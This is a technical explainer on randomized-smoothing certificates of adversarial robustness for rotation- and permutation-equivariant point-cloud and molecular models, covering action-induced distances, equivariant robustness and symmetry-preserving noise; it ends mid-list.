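# Certifying the adversarial robustness of rotation- and permutation-equivariant models with randomized smoothing

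## Background: symmetry, adversarial perturbations and randomized smoothing

A point cloud is a set of positions in space, such as the reflections that a laser scanner records from a street, or points sampled from the surface of a chair. A molecule can be described similarly, by the position and chemical element of each atom. Neural networks classify point clouds and predict the properties of molecules. Many of these networks have a symmetry built in, so that rotating the chair does not change its predicted label, and rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. As with most other neural networks, a small, well-chosen change to the input can completely change their output.

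Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no change to a given input within a stated distance will alter the prediction. It runs a model on many noisy copies of the input, combines the outputs into one prediction, and uses them to compute how far the input can move without changing that prediction. For a model with a symmetry, one also has to decide what counts as a small change, since a rotated molecule is still the same molecule. The noise must also be chosen to preserve the symmetry, which smoothing can otherwise lose.

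### Coordinates and distance

Write the N points as a matrix X with N rows and three columns, one row per point. The Frobenius distance between two such matrices is the square root of the summed squared differences between all their entries:

‖X − X′‖ = √( Σₙ Σ_d (Xₙd − X′ₙd)² )

The Frobenius distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the lists of all 3N coordinates. It adds up over points, so its values are easy to misjudge. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses clouds of 1,024 points, scaled to fit inside a ball of radius one. Moving one of those points by 0.32 gives a Frobenius distance of 0.32, and so does moving every point by 0.01.

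The distance also compares the matrices row by row. If two points are one unit apart, listing them in the opposite order gives a matrix at distance √2 from the original, although neither point has moved.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element, and an inverse for every element. A group action defines how each element g transforms an object X, written g • X. Applying h and then g must give the same result as applying the combined element g·h. The orbit of X is the set of all g • X, where g ranges over the group.

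Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) stress in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* that the same group may act differently on inputs and outputs. A model f is equivariant if f(g • X) = g • f(X) for every input X and group element g. It is invariant if f(g • X) = f(X), the special case where the group leaves outputs unchanged.

- **A rotated chair.** A rotation matrix R turns every row of X and produces XRᵀ. The label "chair" stays as it was, so the task is invariant.
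- **A rotated molecule.** The forces on the atoms form another matrix F with N rows and three columns. When the molecule turns, the forces turn with it and become FRᵀ. A model whose forces stayed constant here would be wrong.
- **The same points in another order.** A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column, reorders the rows and produces PX. The chair's label does not change. The rows of the force matrix have to follow their atoms, so F becomes PF.

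Four groups come up repeatedly.

| Group | Elements | Coordinates X become | Forces F become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S_N | reorderings of N points | PX | PF |
| SO(3) | rotations | XRᵀ | FRᵀ |
| SE(3) | rotations and translations | XRᵀ + 1tᵀ | FRᵀ |
| E(3) | rotations, reflections and translations | XAᵀ + 1tᵀ | FAᵀ |

Here t is a translation vector and 1 is a column of N ones, so adding 1tᵀ adds t to every row. A is any matrix with AᵀA = I, and it is a rotation matrix if its determinant is also 1. Translation doesn't affect the forces, because moving the whole molecule doesn't change the distances between its atoms.

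All four groups act by isometries, so transforming both X and X′ by the same element does not change the Frobenius distance between them. However, the distance between X and its own transformed version g • X can be very large.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, small by some measure, chosen to change the model's prediction. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call an attack of size L successful if it finds a perturbation of norm at most L that changes the predicted class. Their example is a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake the sign for a yield sign. On point clouds, attackers have moved, inserted and deleted points, in some cases physically, through the laser scanner. The worst case also matters without an attacker,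 because it bounds the harm from measurement error.

A classifier is robust if it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of the original input. This is too strict for outputs such as forces. Under the general definition by Schuchardt and co-authors, the output may instead change by up to a tolerance δ.

One can test a defense by attacking it, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack does not work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defenses tested this way, and Schuchardt and Günnemann report the same for point clouds. A certificate is a proof of robustness to all perturbations up to a certain size, including those that no known attack finds. Most certificates are conservative, so a method may fail to certify robustness even when no successful attack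 exists.

A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class, but it does not show that the prediction is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the certified input may itself be misclassified or already under attack. Their example is a classifier that favors the same class with probability 0.75 on every input, which is useless even though every input gets a certificate.

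Some certification methods trace a perturbation's possible effects through the network layer by layer, which ties them to particular architectures. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, which matters here because no layer-by-layer certificates existed for rotation-invariant models when Schuchardt and Günnemann wrote in 2022.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Three papers from 2018 and 2019 established the method. Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy, which randomizes computations on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and obtained the first certificate that scaled to large ImageNet classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, derived a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, a measure of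 how much two probability distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote probabilities, and their version is now standard.

Call the original network the base model h. The smoothed model f returns the class that h is most likely to output when every coordinate of X receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

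1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, for instance 100, and run h on each. The class with the most votes becomes the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger batch of n copies and count the votes k for the candidate. Cohen and colleagues use n = 100,000, Schuchardt and Günnemann 10,000.
3. Turn k into a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound: p is the probability at which k or more votes out of n would turn up with a chance of exactly α. Both papers set α to 0.001.
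4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the certified radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF).

The second batch has to be fresh because the winning class's share of a noisy vote tends to exceed its true probability, so reusing those votes would overstate that probability. With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, a returned radius is valid, meaning that f gives the candidate class for every X′ closer to X than the radius. A two-class form of the radius, (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), uses a lower bound p_A on the probability of the top class and an upper bound p_B on that of the runner-up. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the formula in step 4.

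Every noisy copy has to count toward n. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examine systems that discard some copies before the vote, for example those on which the model is unsure. In their one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1, the leading class has 57.6% of the retained votes and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.191, but the prediction flips at a distance of 0.1. The ordinary radius remains valid if the retained inputs form a convex set. For arbitrary filters, a valid radius can be obtained by computing the probabilities as shares of all copies, including discarded ones, and using the two-class form. Molecular arrangements without overlapping atoms do not form a convex set, so the ordinary radius is not guaranteed if noisy copies with overlaps are discarded.

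For σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the inverse normal CDF of p is 1.2816, so the certified radius is 0.256. To reach p = 0.9 with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the candidate needs about 9,090 votes, because the lower confidence bound is almost a percentage point below the observed vote share. The bound of Li and colleagues would give a radius of 0.206 for the same probabilities.

For a cloud of 1,024 points, the noise has a Frobenius norm of about 11, more than forty times the radius of 0.256. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the method as using large random perturbations to drown out small adversarial ones. The radius is also small compared with the effect of a rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann turned handwritten digits into flat point clouds with an average norm of 10.67, and rotating a cloud of that norm by two degrees moves it by 0.37. A certificate in Frobenius distance therefore does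 not cover even that rotation, although the rotation cannot change the prediction of a rotation-invariant model.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The formula assumes only that the base model's probability for the top class is at least p. The proof works by finding the worst model that meets this condition.

Noisy copies of X follow a Gaussian centered at X, and noisy copies of the input perturbed by a fixed Δ follow the same Gaussian centered at X + Δ. The region of input space where the base model outputs the top class must have probability at least p under the first Gaussian. Among models that meet this condition, the worst is the one whose region has the lowest probability under the second Gaussian.

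This is a budgeting problem. Each location Z adds some probability under the first Gaussian, which the region needs, and some under the second, which the worst model should avoid. The best strategy is to include locations in increasing order of the ratio between the second density and the first, and to stop once the region holds a share p. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, proves that no other region does better. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio is

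exp( ⟨Δ, Z − X⟩/σ² − ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) )

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. The ratio depends on Z only through its position along the direction of Δ. Locations with equal ratios therefore form flat sheets at right angles to Δ, and the region is everything on one side of such a sheet: a half-space. To hold a share p of the first Gaussian, its boundary must lie at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from X in the direction of Δ.

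Moving the Gaussian toward the boundary by ‖Δ‖ leaves the top class with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖Δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example above, a perturbation of size 0.1 can lower the top class from 0.9 to 0.783 at worst, and one of size 0.256 can bring it down to one half.

The bound is tight because the half-space model is itself consistent with p, so no larger radius can be certified from p alone. The true radius for a particular network may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that never changes its prediction, even though its certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. Knowing more than p about the base model can also make a larger certificate possible. For example, a half-space classifier on point-cloud coordinates is generally not rotation-invariant, so knowing that the base model is rotation-invariant generally rules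 out the worst case assumed in the proof.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of noise

To compare models, researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs whose prediction is correct and has a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors. At r = 0, this is the accuracy of the smoothed model.

Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, show how σ drives the trade-off.

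| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes ordinary predictions worse. The drop to zero at σ = 0.25 is a sampling effect. Even if all n copies vote for the same class, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's probability is only α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limits the radius to 3.81σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.20σ, so ten times the computation raises it by less than a fifth. The number of copies matters much less for inputs with a closer vote.

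A base model trained only on clean inputs will usually misclassify the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues, like Schuchardt and Günnemann, add noise of the same σ during training. Certifying each ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. However, the certificate applies to the ideal smoothed model, so an attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the true winner but can make the vote so close that a small sample leads to an abstention.

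A diffusion model now often removes the noise from each copy of the input before a pretrained classifier classifies it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) raises certified accuracy further by training the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors. *RRISE* (2026) reduces computation by replacing the thousands of noisy evaluations per input with a single pass through a surrogate network, at nearly the same certified accuracy.

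## Choosing the symmetry group and the distance to certify

Suppose a molecule has two identical atoms, at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Moving each atom outward by 0.1 makes the bond 10% longer but changes the point cloud by a Frobenius distance of only 0.14. Rotating the original pair by 90 degrees about the z-axis changes the cloud by 2, although it is still the same molecule. Raising ε to 2 would cover the rotated molecule, but it would also cover an input with both atoms at the origin, at distance 1.41, which a model should not give the same prediction.

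The same problem arises for outputs. Suppose the atoms attract each other, with forces (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). After the turn, the correct forces are (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so each force vector has changed by 1.41. With a small tolerance δ, the ordinary definition classifies a model that is right both times as non-robust, and one that keeps returning the old forces, which now point at right angles to the bond, as robust.

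Schuchardt and colleagues therefore redefine both distances. They start from the task, meaning the unknown true function y that the model approximates. Nobody can write down y for molecular forces, but we know from physics that y(g • X) = g • y(X) for every rotation g.

### Three requirements for an input distance

Let d be the distance one would use if the task had no symmetry, such as the Frobenius distance. Schuchardt and colleagues ask for a new distance d̂ with three properties:

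1. All symmetric forms of a perturbed input are equally far away: d̂(X, g • X′) = d̂(X, X′) for every g in the group. Otherwise a model could be robust to X′ and fail on a rotated copy of it.
2. Inputs that were close stay close: d̂(X, X′) ≤ d(X, X′). Sensor noise and measurement errors are usually not group transformations, and the model should withstand them too.
3. Among all functions with these two properties, d̂ is the largest for every pair of inputs. Without this condition, a distance of zero between all inputs would qualify.

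Their Proposition 1 states that exactly one function meets all three requirements, the action-induced distance:

d̂(X, X′) = min over g in G of d(X, g • X′)

To prove this, let γ be any function with the first two properties. Then γ(X, X′) = γ(X, g • X′) ≤ d(X, g • X′) for every g, so γ(X, X′) is at most the minimum above. The minimum also has both properties. Replacing X′ by h • X′ doesn't change it, because g·h runs through the whole group as g does, and choosing the identity for g shows that it is at most d(X, X′). The minimum is therefore the unique largest function with both properties.

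When the group acts by isometries, transforming X instead of X′ gives the same result, so d̂ measures the distance between the orbits of X and X′ and inherits the triangle inequality from d.

The inputs within d̂-distance ε of X are exactly those an attacker can produce by perturbing X by at most ε in the original distance and then applying any group element, which does not count toward ε.

### Correspondence and registration distance

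For reorderings alone, the formula gives the correspondence distance:

min over P of ‖X − PX′‖

It matches each point of one cloud with exactly one point of the other, choosing the matching with the smallest sum of squared distances. Adding rotations and translations gives the registration distance:

min over P, R, t of ‖X − P(X′Rᵀ + 1tᵀ)‖

These transformations are isometries. Applying the same one to both clouds gives a distance of ‖P(X − X′)Rᵀ‖, which equals ‖X − X′‖ because P only reorders the rows and R preserves their lengths. The distances for the two-atom molecule are as follows.

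| Change | Frobenius | Correspondence | Registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each atom moved outward by 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Rows listed in the opposite order | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Turned by 90° | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Turned by 90°, each atom moved outward by 0.1 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.14 |

A larger group can only lower the distance, so the same ε covers more inputs. Both distances were in use long before 2023, and the same construction applied to graphs gives the graph edit distance. Schuchardt and colleagues add the argument that robustness for symmetric tasks should be measured with these distances.

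### Equivariant robustness

The action-induced distance does not work for outputs. If a model always returned forces at right angles to the true ones, the best rotation would align its forces for the two-atom molecule with the correct ones, and the distance would be zero. The comparison has to use the rotation that acted on the input.

Schuchardt and colleagues call a prediction f(X) equivariant-robust, for a group G, a budget ε and a tolerance δ, if

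d_out( f(X), g⁻¹ • f(g • X′) ) ≤ δ

for every g in G and every X′ with d(X, X′) ≤ ε. In words: perturb the molecule slightly, turn it, predict the forces, turn the forces back, and only then compare them with the original prediction. In the example, turning (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) back by 90 degrees restores the original forces, so the correct model has a difference of zero. The model with constant forces now has a difference of 1.41 per atom. For a classifier, turning back does nothing, because the group leaves labels unchanged.

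If the group contains only the identity, the definition reduces to ordinary adversarial robustness. If ε = 0, δ bounds the equivariance error, which measures how far a model's outputs deviate from transforming correctly. The group is the task's symmetry group, and the model need not be equivariant to it.

When only part of the output matters, such as the forces on two particular atoms, one must undo the group action on the whole output before selecting the rows for those atoms. Rows 3 and 7 may belong to other atoms after a reordering, so selecting rows first would make a perfectly equivariant model seem to fail. The definition can also limit the perturbation of each point, in addition to the total budget ε, so that an attacker cannot use all of ε on one point.

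### Why an equivariant model needs only an ordinary certificate

Checking the definition directly would require searching over all perturbations and all group elements, and even computing the distance is often intractable. Proposition 2 of Schuchardt and colleagues removes the search over the group. If f is equivariant under G, then f(X) is equivariant-robust exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense, with the same ε and δ.

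For the proof, use equivariance to replace f(g • X′) by g • f(X′). Then

g⁻¹ • f(g • X′) = g⁻¹ • g • f(X′) = f(X′)

and the condition becomes d_out(f(X), f(X′)) ≤ δ for every X′ within ε. The group element has disappeared.

If a model is equivariant under reorderings, rotations and translations, a certificate in Frobenius distance is therefore also a certificate in registration distance. Finding the best alignment is necessary only to check whether a particular perturbed input lies within the radius, not to obtain the certificate.

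If a model is exactly equivariant under an isometric group, its ordinary certificates extend to the action-induced distance, so earlier certificates for such models also cover more than originally stated. Researchers still commonly measure perturbations with an ordinary distance. For example, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), which studies how equivariant convolutions affect robustness, bounds them by a p-norm.

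If the model is not equivariant, only half of the proposition holds. An ordinary attack still disproves equivariant robustness, because the identity is one of the allowed group elements, but an ordinary certificate no longer proves it, because some rotation might change the output. With randomized smoothing, the smoothed model must be equivariant, and an equivariant base model does not guarantee this.

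### Which transformations belong in the group

Proposition 2 holds for every group under which the model is equivariant, whether or not the task has that symmetry. If a rotation-invariant digit classifier has a certified radius around a handwritten 6, it will also provably classify the upside-down image as a 6, even though people read that image as a 9. The orbit-based certificate of Schuchardt and Günnemann likewise extends the region of constant predictions, whether or not they should be constant there. The choice of group therefore needs its own justification.

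**Rotations.** Schuchardt and colleagues contrast reading digits with marking cell nuclei in microscope images. The orientation of a microscope image carries no information, so the marked regions should rotate with the image. The symmetry group should therefore include rotations for marking nuclei but not for reading digits.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the minimum error caused by choosing the wrong symmetry group. An invariant classifier must give all inputs in an orbit the same label, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common true label in each orbit. The inputs it still mislabels, added up over all orbits, give a lower bound on the error that holds however the classifier is trained. If 6s and 9s share orbits and are equally frequent, the classifier must mislabel at least half of them.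 They make up a fifth of all digits, so the total error is at least 10%.

A network invariant to quarter turns and flips correctly classified 63% of printed 6s and 76% of printed 9s, compared with 95% and 96% for an ordinary convolutional network. The invariant network's overall accuracy of 92.5% slightly exceeded the bound. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fonts in which a rotated 9 differs from a 6.

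For regression, the bound on the mean squared error is the variance of the target within each orbit, averaged over orbits. The bound also applies to a force model that is invariant where it should be equivariant. If molecules appear in all orientations equally often, the forces in an orbit average to zero, so the best such model predicts zero force.

Chairs and tables are a harder case than digits because a chair on its side is still a chair, but no chair lies on its side in ModelNet40, a standard set of 12,311 computer-designed objects. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell original samples from randomly rotated ones. If a dataset had no preferred orientation, the classifier could do no better than chance. It was right 94% of the time on ModelNet40 and 98% of the time on QM9, a set of small molecules.

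They also compared models on ModelNet40, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy, original test set |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on original orientations | 78% |
| Trained on rotated copies | 62% |
| Rotation symmetry built in | 60% |

The accuracy of the model trained on original orientations fell to 17% when the test objects were rotated. For a robot that sees only upright furniture, orientation is useful evidence, so the symmetry group might include only reorderings and rotations about the vertical axis. If objects can appear in any orientation, full rotation invariance is worth the loss in accuracy. On QM9, by contrast, training on rotated copies or building in the symmetry helped or did no significant harm for nearly all properties, even on the aligned test molecules.

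**Reflections.** Some molecules cannot be rotated to coincide with their mirror image. Chemists call the two forms enantiomers. In isolation, they have the same energy, and the forces on one are the mirrored forces on the other. E(3) is therefore as justified as SE(3) for energies and forces.

Enantiomers, molecules that are mirror images of each other, can behave differently in a handed environment. *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021) tests how well models predict the way enantiomers rotate polarized light and how well they dock into a protein. A simpler test in the same paper is to label a carbon center as R or S, the names for its two possible arrangements. Two SE(3)-invariant networks, ChIRo and SphereNet, labeled more than 98% of centers correctly. The E(3)-invariant networks SchNet and DimeNet++ failed to learn the distinction,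 and DimeNet++ again did no better than chance in *Chi-Geometry* (2025).

Generators have the same limitation. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) reports an experiment with 48 molecules in which an E(3)-equivariant generator was equally likely to produce either mirror-image form.

If the group includes reflections, a molecule's two enantiomers are at distance zero. An E(3)-invariant docking model would therefore be certified to predict the same score for both, even if only one fits the protein. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with handwritten digits, where accuracy on 2s fell from 98.6% to 91.8% with the invariant network because a flipped 2 resembles a 5.

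The order of points in a cloud is usually arbitrary, so reorderings are the safest choice of symmetry. For molecules, a reordering must move each atom's element together with its position. If the list of elements stays fixed, only exchanges between atoms of the same element are symmetries, because swapping the positions of a carbon and a hydrogen atom generally gives a different molecule.

**Scaling.** Scaling does not belong in the group, even though a larger model of a chair is still a chair, because it is not an isometry. Multiplying two clouds by c multiplies the distance between them by c. If one minimizes only over scalings of X′, doubling the size of X doubles the action-induced distance, so a fixed ε allows a larger relative change to a small object than to a large one. If one minimizes over scalings of both clouds, the distance between any two objects becomes zero, because shrinking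 both toward the origin brings them arbitrarily close together.

Schuchardt and colleagues show that minimizing over transformations of both inputs breaks their third requirement whenever it gives a smaller value than transforming X′ alone. As an alternative for such groups, they suggest keeping the original distance between X and X′ but letting any two group elements g and h act on them:

d_out( h⁻¹ • f(h • X), g⁻¹ • f(g • X′) ) ≤ δ

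This requires robustness for all transformed versions of the clean input at once. That is a different property from the robustness of one prediction, and they advise anyone who certifies it to say so. In practice, one can first rescale every point cloud to a standard size and report the certified radius in those units. Scaling is not a symmetry for molecules, because stretching all bonds by 10% changes the energy.

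### Chamfer and Hausdorff distances

Papers on point cloud attacks often use two other distances that ignore the order of points, Chamfer and Hausdorff. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) defines the Chamfer distance as the average squared distance from each point of the perturbed cloud to the nearest point of the original, and the Hausdorff distance as the largest of these squared distances.

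Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, and each perturbed point is still closest to its own original position. Moving one point by 1 or every point by 1/32 gives a Chamfer distance of about 0.001. The Hausdorff distance is 1 when one point moves and 0.001 when they all do. The correspondence distance is 1 in both cases, so it is no better than the Chamfer distance at identifying outliers.

A limit on the Chamfer distance does not stop an attack from moving individual points far. With a 30 cm limit, the attack in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) moved only a few points, but moved them far. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) reports that when the attacker may add points, a Hausdorff limit leaves fewer outliers than a Chamfer limit. The Chamfer distance also violates the triangle inequality, as *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point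 Clouds* (2019) points out.

The one-directional versions have a more serious flaw because neither distance requires a one-to-one matching. If all points of a chair move onto one of them, the distance is zero even though the chair's shape is lost. Measuring in both directions fixes this case. The correspondence distance is large here without that fix because it matches each original point to its own partner.

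Chamfer and Hausdorff distance are both compatible with the definition of equivariant robustness. They are already invariant to reordering, so minimizing over reorderings leaves them unchanged. Rotating only one of the clouds can change them, so one would still have to minimize over rotations. But Gaussian smoothing proves robustness in Frobenius distance, and Proposition 2 converts this into a guarantee in correspondence or registration distance. It does not give a certificate in Chamfer or Hausdorff distance, because clouds that are close by those measures can be far apart in correspondence distance.

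### When the symmetry is uncertain

This approach assumes that one knows the symmetry of a task whose true function is unknown. Schuchardt and colleagues list this as a limitation, but argue that it matters little for graphs, point clouds and molecules, where equivariant models are already standard. Their argument is convincing for molecular forces, where the symmetry follows from physics, and for reordering the points in a cloud, but weaker for rotating furniture, as the results on ModelNet40 show.

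One response is to learn the symmetry from data. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) lets each layer of a network learn which rotations to treat alike. In one test, networks saw handwritten 6s in all orientations and had to label them "six" if they were rotated by up to 90 degrees either way and "nine" otherwise. The fully rotation-equivariant network scored 50%, the same as guessing, while the partially equivariant network scored 100%.

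The difference was smaller on ordinary photographs. Partial equivariance raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 51.6% to 57.3% in one configuration. It made almost no difference on digits with random rotations. *RECON* (2025) similarly finds the natural poses of each kind of object and distinguishes 6 from 9.

Such methods help in choosing a model, but they cannot replace prior knowledge in a proof. If rotated chairs never occur in the data, no labeled example shows whether rotation preserves the label. The test by Lawrence and colleagues detects preferred orientations in the dataset, but it does not determine the right answer for a rotated input.

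A learned range of rotations is usually not a group either. Rotations of up to 30 degrees, for example, are not closed under composition, because two rotations of 30 degrees make one of 60. Minimizing over that range therefore does not give all symmetric forms the same distance. One can still restrict g to this range in the definition of equivariant robustness, but the guarantee is weaker.

### What a wrong group costs

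A model can be too invariant even without a built-in symmetry. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes inputs whose true class has changed while the model's output has not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used this idea against a certified classifier of handwritten digits. The certificate guaranteed 87% accuracy if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

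Their program looked for a training image of another digit that was close to the original after small rotations and shifts, then moved the original toward it within the limit. They also altered 50 images by hand, and 40 people labeled the results. At least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the 100 automatic images and 88% of the 50 handmade ones.

The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images, roughly as certified. Its accuracy against the human labels was 63% on the automatic images and 12% on the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the certified distance covered changes that turned one digit into another.

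Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the task if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because one example per class would then be enough to classify every input correctly by its nearest example. The action-induced distance is not aligned, and it corrects only the part of the mismatch between distance and class that comes from a known symmetry.

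That part is still worth correcting. When Tramèr and colleagues trained robust models on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which keep their labels, the models agreed with people more often on the altered images. Those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

With an ordinary norm, choosing ε smaller than the distance to the nearest input of another true class keeps such inputs out of the certified region. The model can still be too invariant elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models robust only to very small perturbations, below 0.1 per pixel, were more vulnerable to their altered images than undefended models. Choosing the wrong group removes even this limited protection. If a 9 is a rotated 6, the action-induced distance between them is zero, so every ε covers both. Leaving rotations out of the stated distance does not help if the network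 itself is rotation-invariant, because it will still give both digits the same label.

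## Choosing noise and an aggregation rule that keep the symmetry

Proposition 2 applies only if the smoothed model keeps the base model's symmetry. That depends on the noise and the aggregation rule, and several popular choices break the symmetry.

### The condition and its proof

Smoothing has three stages. Adding noise to the input X gives a distribution of noisy copies, μ_X. The base model h turns this into a distribution of outputs, and the aggregation rule ξ turns the outputs into one prediction, f(X). Proposition 3 of Schuchardt and colleagues states that f is equivariant under a group if all three of these conditions hold for every group element g:

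1. Transforming the input and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then transforming the noisy copies.
2. The base model is equivariant, so h(g • Z) = g • h(Z) for every Z.
3. Transforming all outputs and then aggregating them gives the same result as aggregating them and then transforming the prediction.

For the proof, write g • ν for the distribution that results from applying g to every sample of a distribution ν, and h(ν) for the one that results from applying h. Each condition then moves g one stage further out:

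f(g • X) = ξ( h( μ_{g•X} ) )
= ξ( h( g • μ_X ) ) by condition 1
= ξ( g • h( μ_X ) ) by condition 2
= g • ξ( h( μ_X ) ) = g • f(X) by condition 3

This means that noisy copies of a rotated molecule have the same distribution as rotated noisy copies of the original. The predicted forces are therefore distributed like the original predictions after rotation, and aggregating them gives the rotated smoothed force.

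The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a classifier that always returns "chair" stays invariant under any noise. If one condition fails, a different proof is needed to show that the smoothed model has the symmetry.

Any processing of a noisy copy before it enters the network counts as part of the base model. Clipping the copy's coordinates to [−1, 1] or rounding them to a grid therefore leaves the ordinary certificate valid, but generally breaks rotation invariance at the second stage.

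### Gaussian noise with a majority vote

Schuchardt and Günnemann show in Theorem 1 that the standard method preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings. This method adds isotropic Gaussian noise, meaning independent noise with the same σ for every coordinate, and takes a majority vote.

The density of a noisy copy Z depends only on its Frobenius distance from X, and these transformations preserve that distance. For a rotation R and noise E,

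(X + E)Rᵀ = XRᵀ + ERᵀ

and the rotated noise ERᵀ has the same distribution as E. The vote only counts labels, which the group leaves unchanged. The theorem treats Euclidean transformations and reorderings separately, but combinations follow immediately, because a prediction that survives each of two transformations also survives one after the other.

A rotation-invariant point cloud classifier stays invariant under standard randomized smoothing, without special treatment. Other kinds of noise can break the symmetry, as can other aggregation rules when the output has a direction.

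### Noise with preferred directions

A base model that labels a point in the plane "near" if it lies within 1.2 of the origin and "far" otherwise is invariant to rotations about the origin. Suppose we smooth this model by adding noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 to each coordinate and taking a majority vote. For the point (1, 0), 52.0% of the noisy copies are near, so the vote is "near". If we rotate the point by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), only 47.8% are near, and the vote changes to "far". This happens because the noisy copies fill a square with sides parallel to the axes, and rotating the point moves this square without rotating it.

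Laplace noise has a similar problem. Its density falls as the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates grows, so its contours are diamonds. At unit scale, the density is 37% of the maximum at an offset of (1, 0) and 24% at (0.71, 0.71), which is equally far away. Both kinds of noise preserve symmetry under reorderings, translations and quarter turns about the coordinate axes. Quarter turns only swap coordinates and change signs, so a test that tries only 90-degree turns will not detect the broken rotational symmetry.

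Laplace noise certifies robustness in ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, which also depends on orientation. A shift by (1, 0) has an ℓ₁ distance of 1, which rises to 1.41 when the shift is rotated by 45 degrees. Small changes to many points also add up quickly in this distance. Moving each of 1,024 points by 0.01 along one axis gives an ℓ₁ distance of 10.24, compared with a Frobenius distance of 0.32.

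Gaussian noise is the only noise with independent coordinates and no preferred direction, a classical result that goes back to Maxwell. If the coordinates may depend on each other, there are alternatives, such as moving each point to a random position in a small ball around it, but each would need its own certificate.

Anisotropic Gaussian noise has a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate i. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, learn these values from data, so that less important coordinates can receive more noise. For Gaussian noise with fixed values, their certificate covers every perturbation δ with

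√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

This region is an ellipsoid. With σ = 0.2 horizontally, σ = 0.4 vertically and p = 0.9, it extends 0.256 horizontally and 0.513 vertically. The largest ball inside it has a radius of 0.256, the same as for σ = 0.2 in all directions, so the certified Frobenius radius grows only if the larger vertical noise raises p. Hong and colleagues also report a number based on the geometric mean of the σᵢ, here 0.323. It reflects the region's volume, but a perturbation of that size can still change the prediction.

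Which symmetries survive depends on how σ varies:

- If it varies only with direction, the noise keeps reorderings and translations, but only those rotations that map the ellipsoid onto itself. A separate vertical σ keeps all rotations about the vertical axis, which makes it a reasonable choice for furniture that always stands upright.
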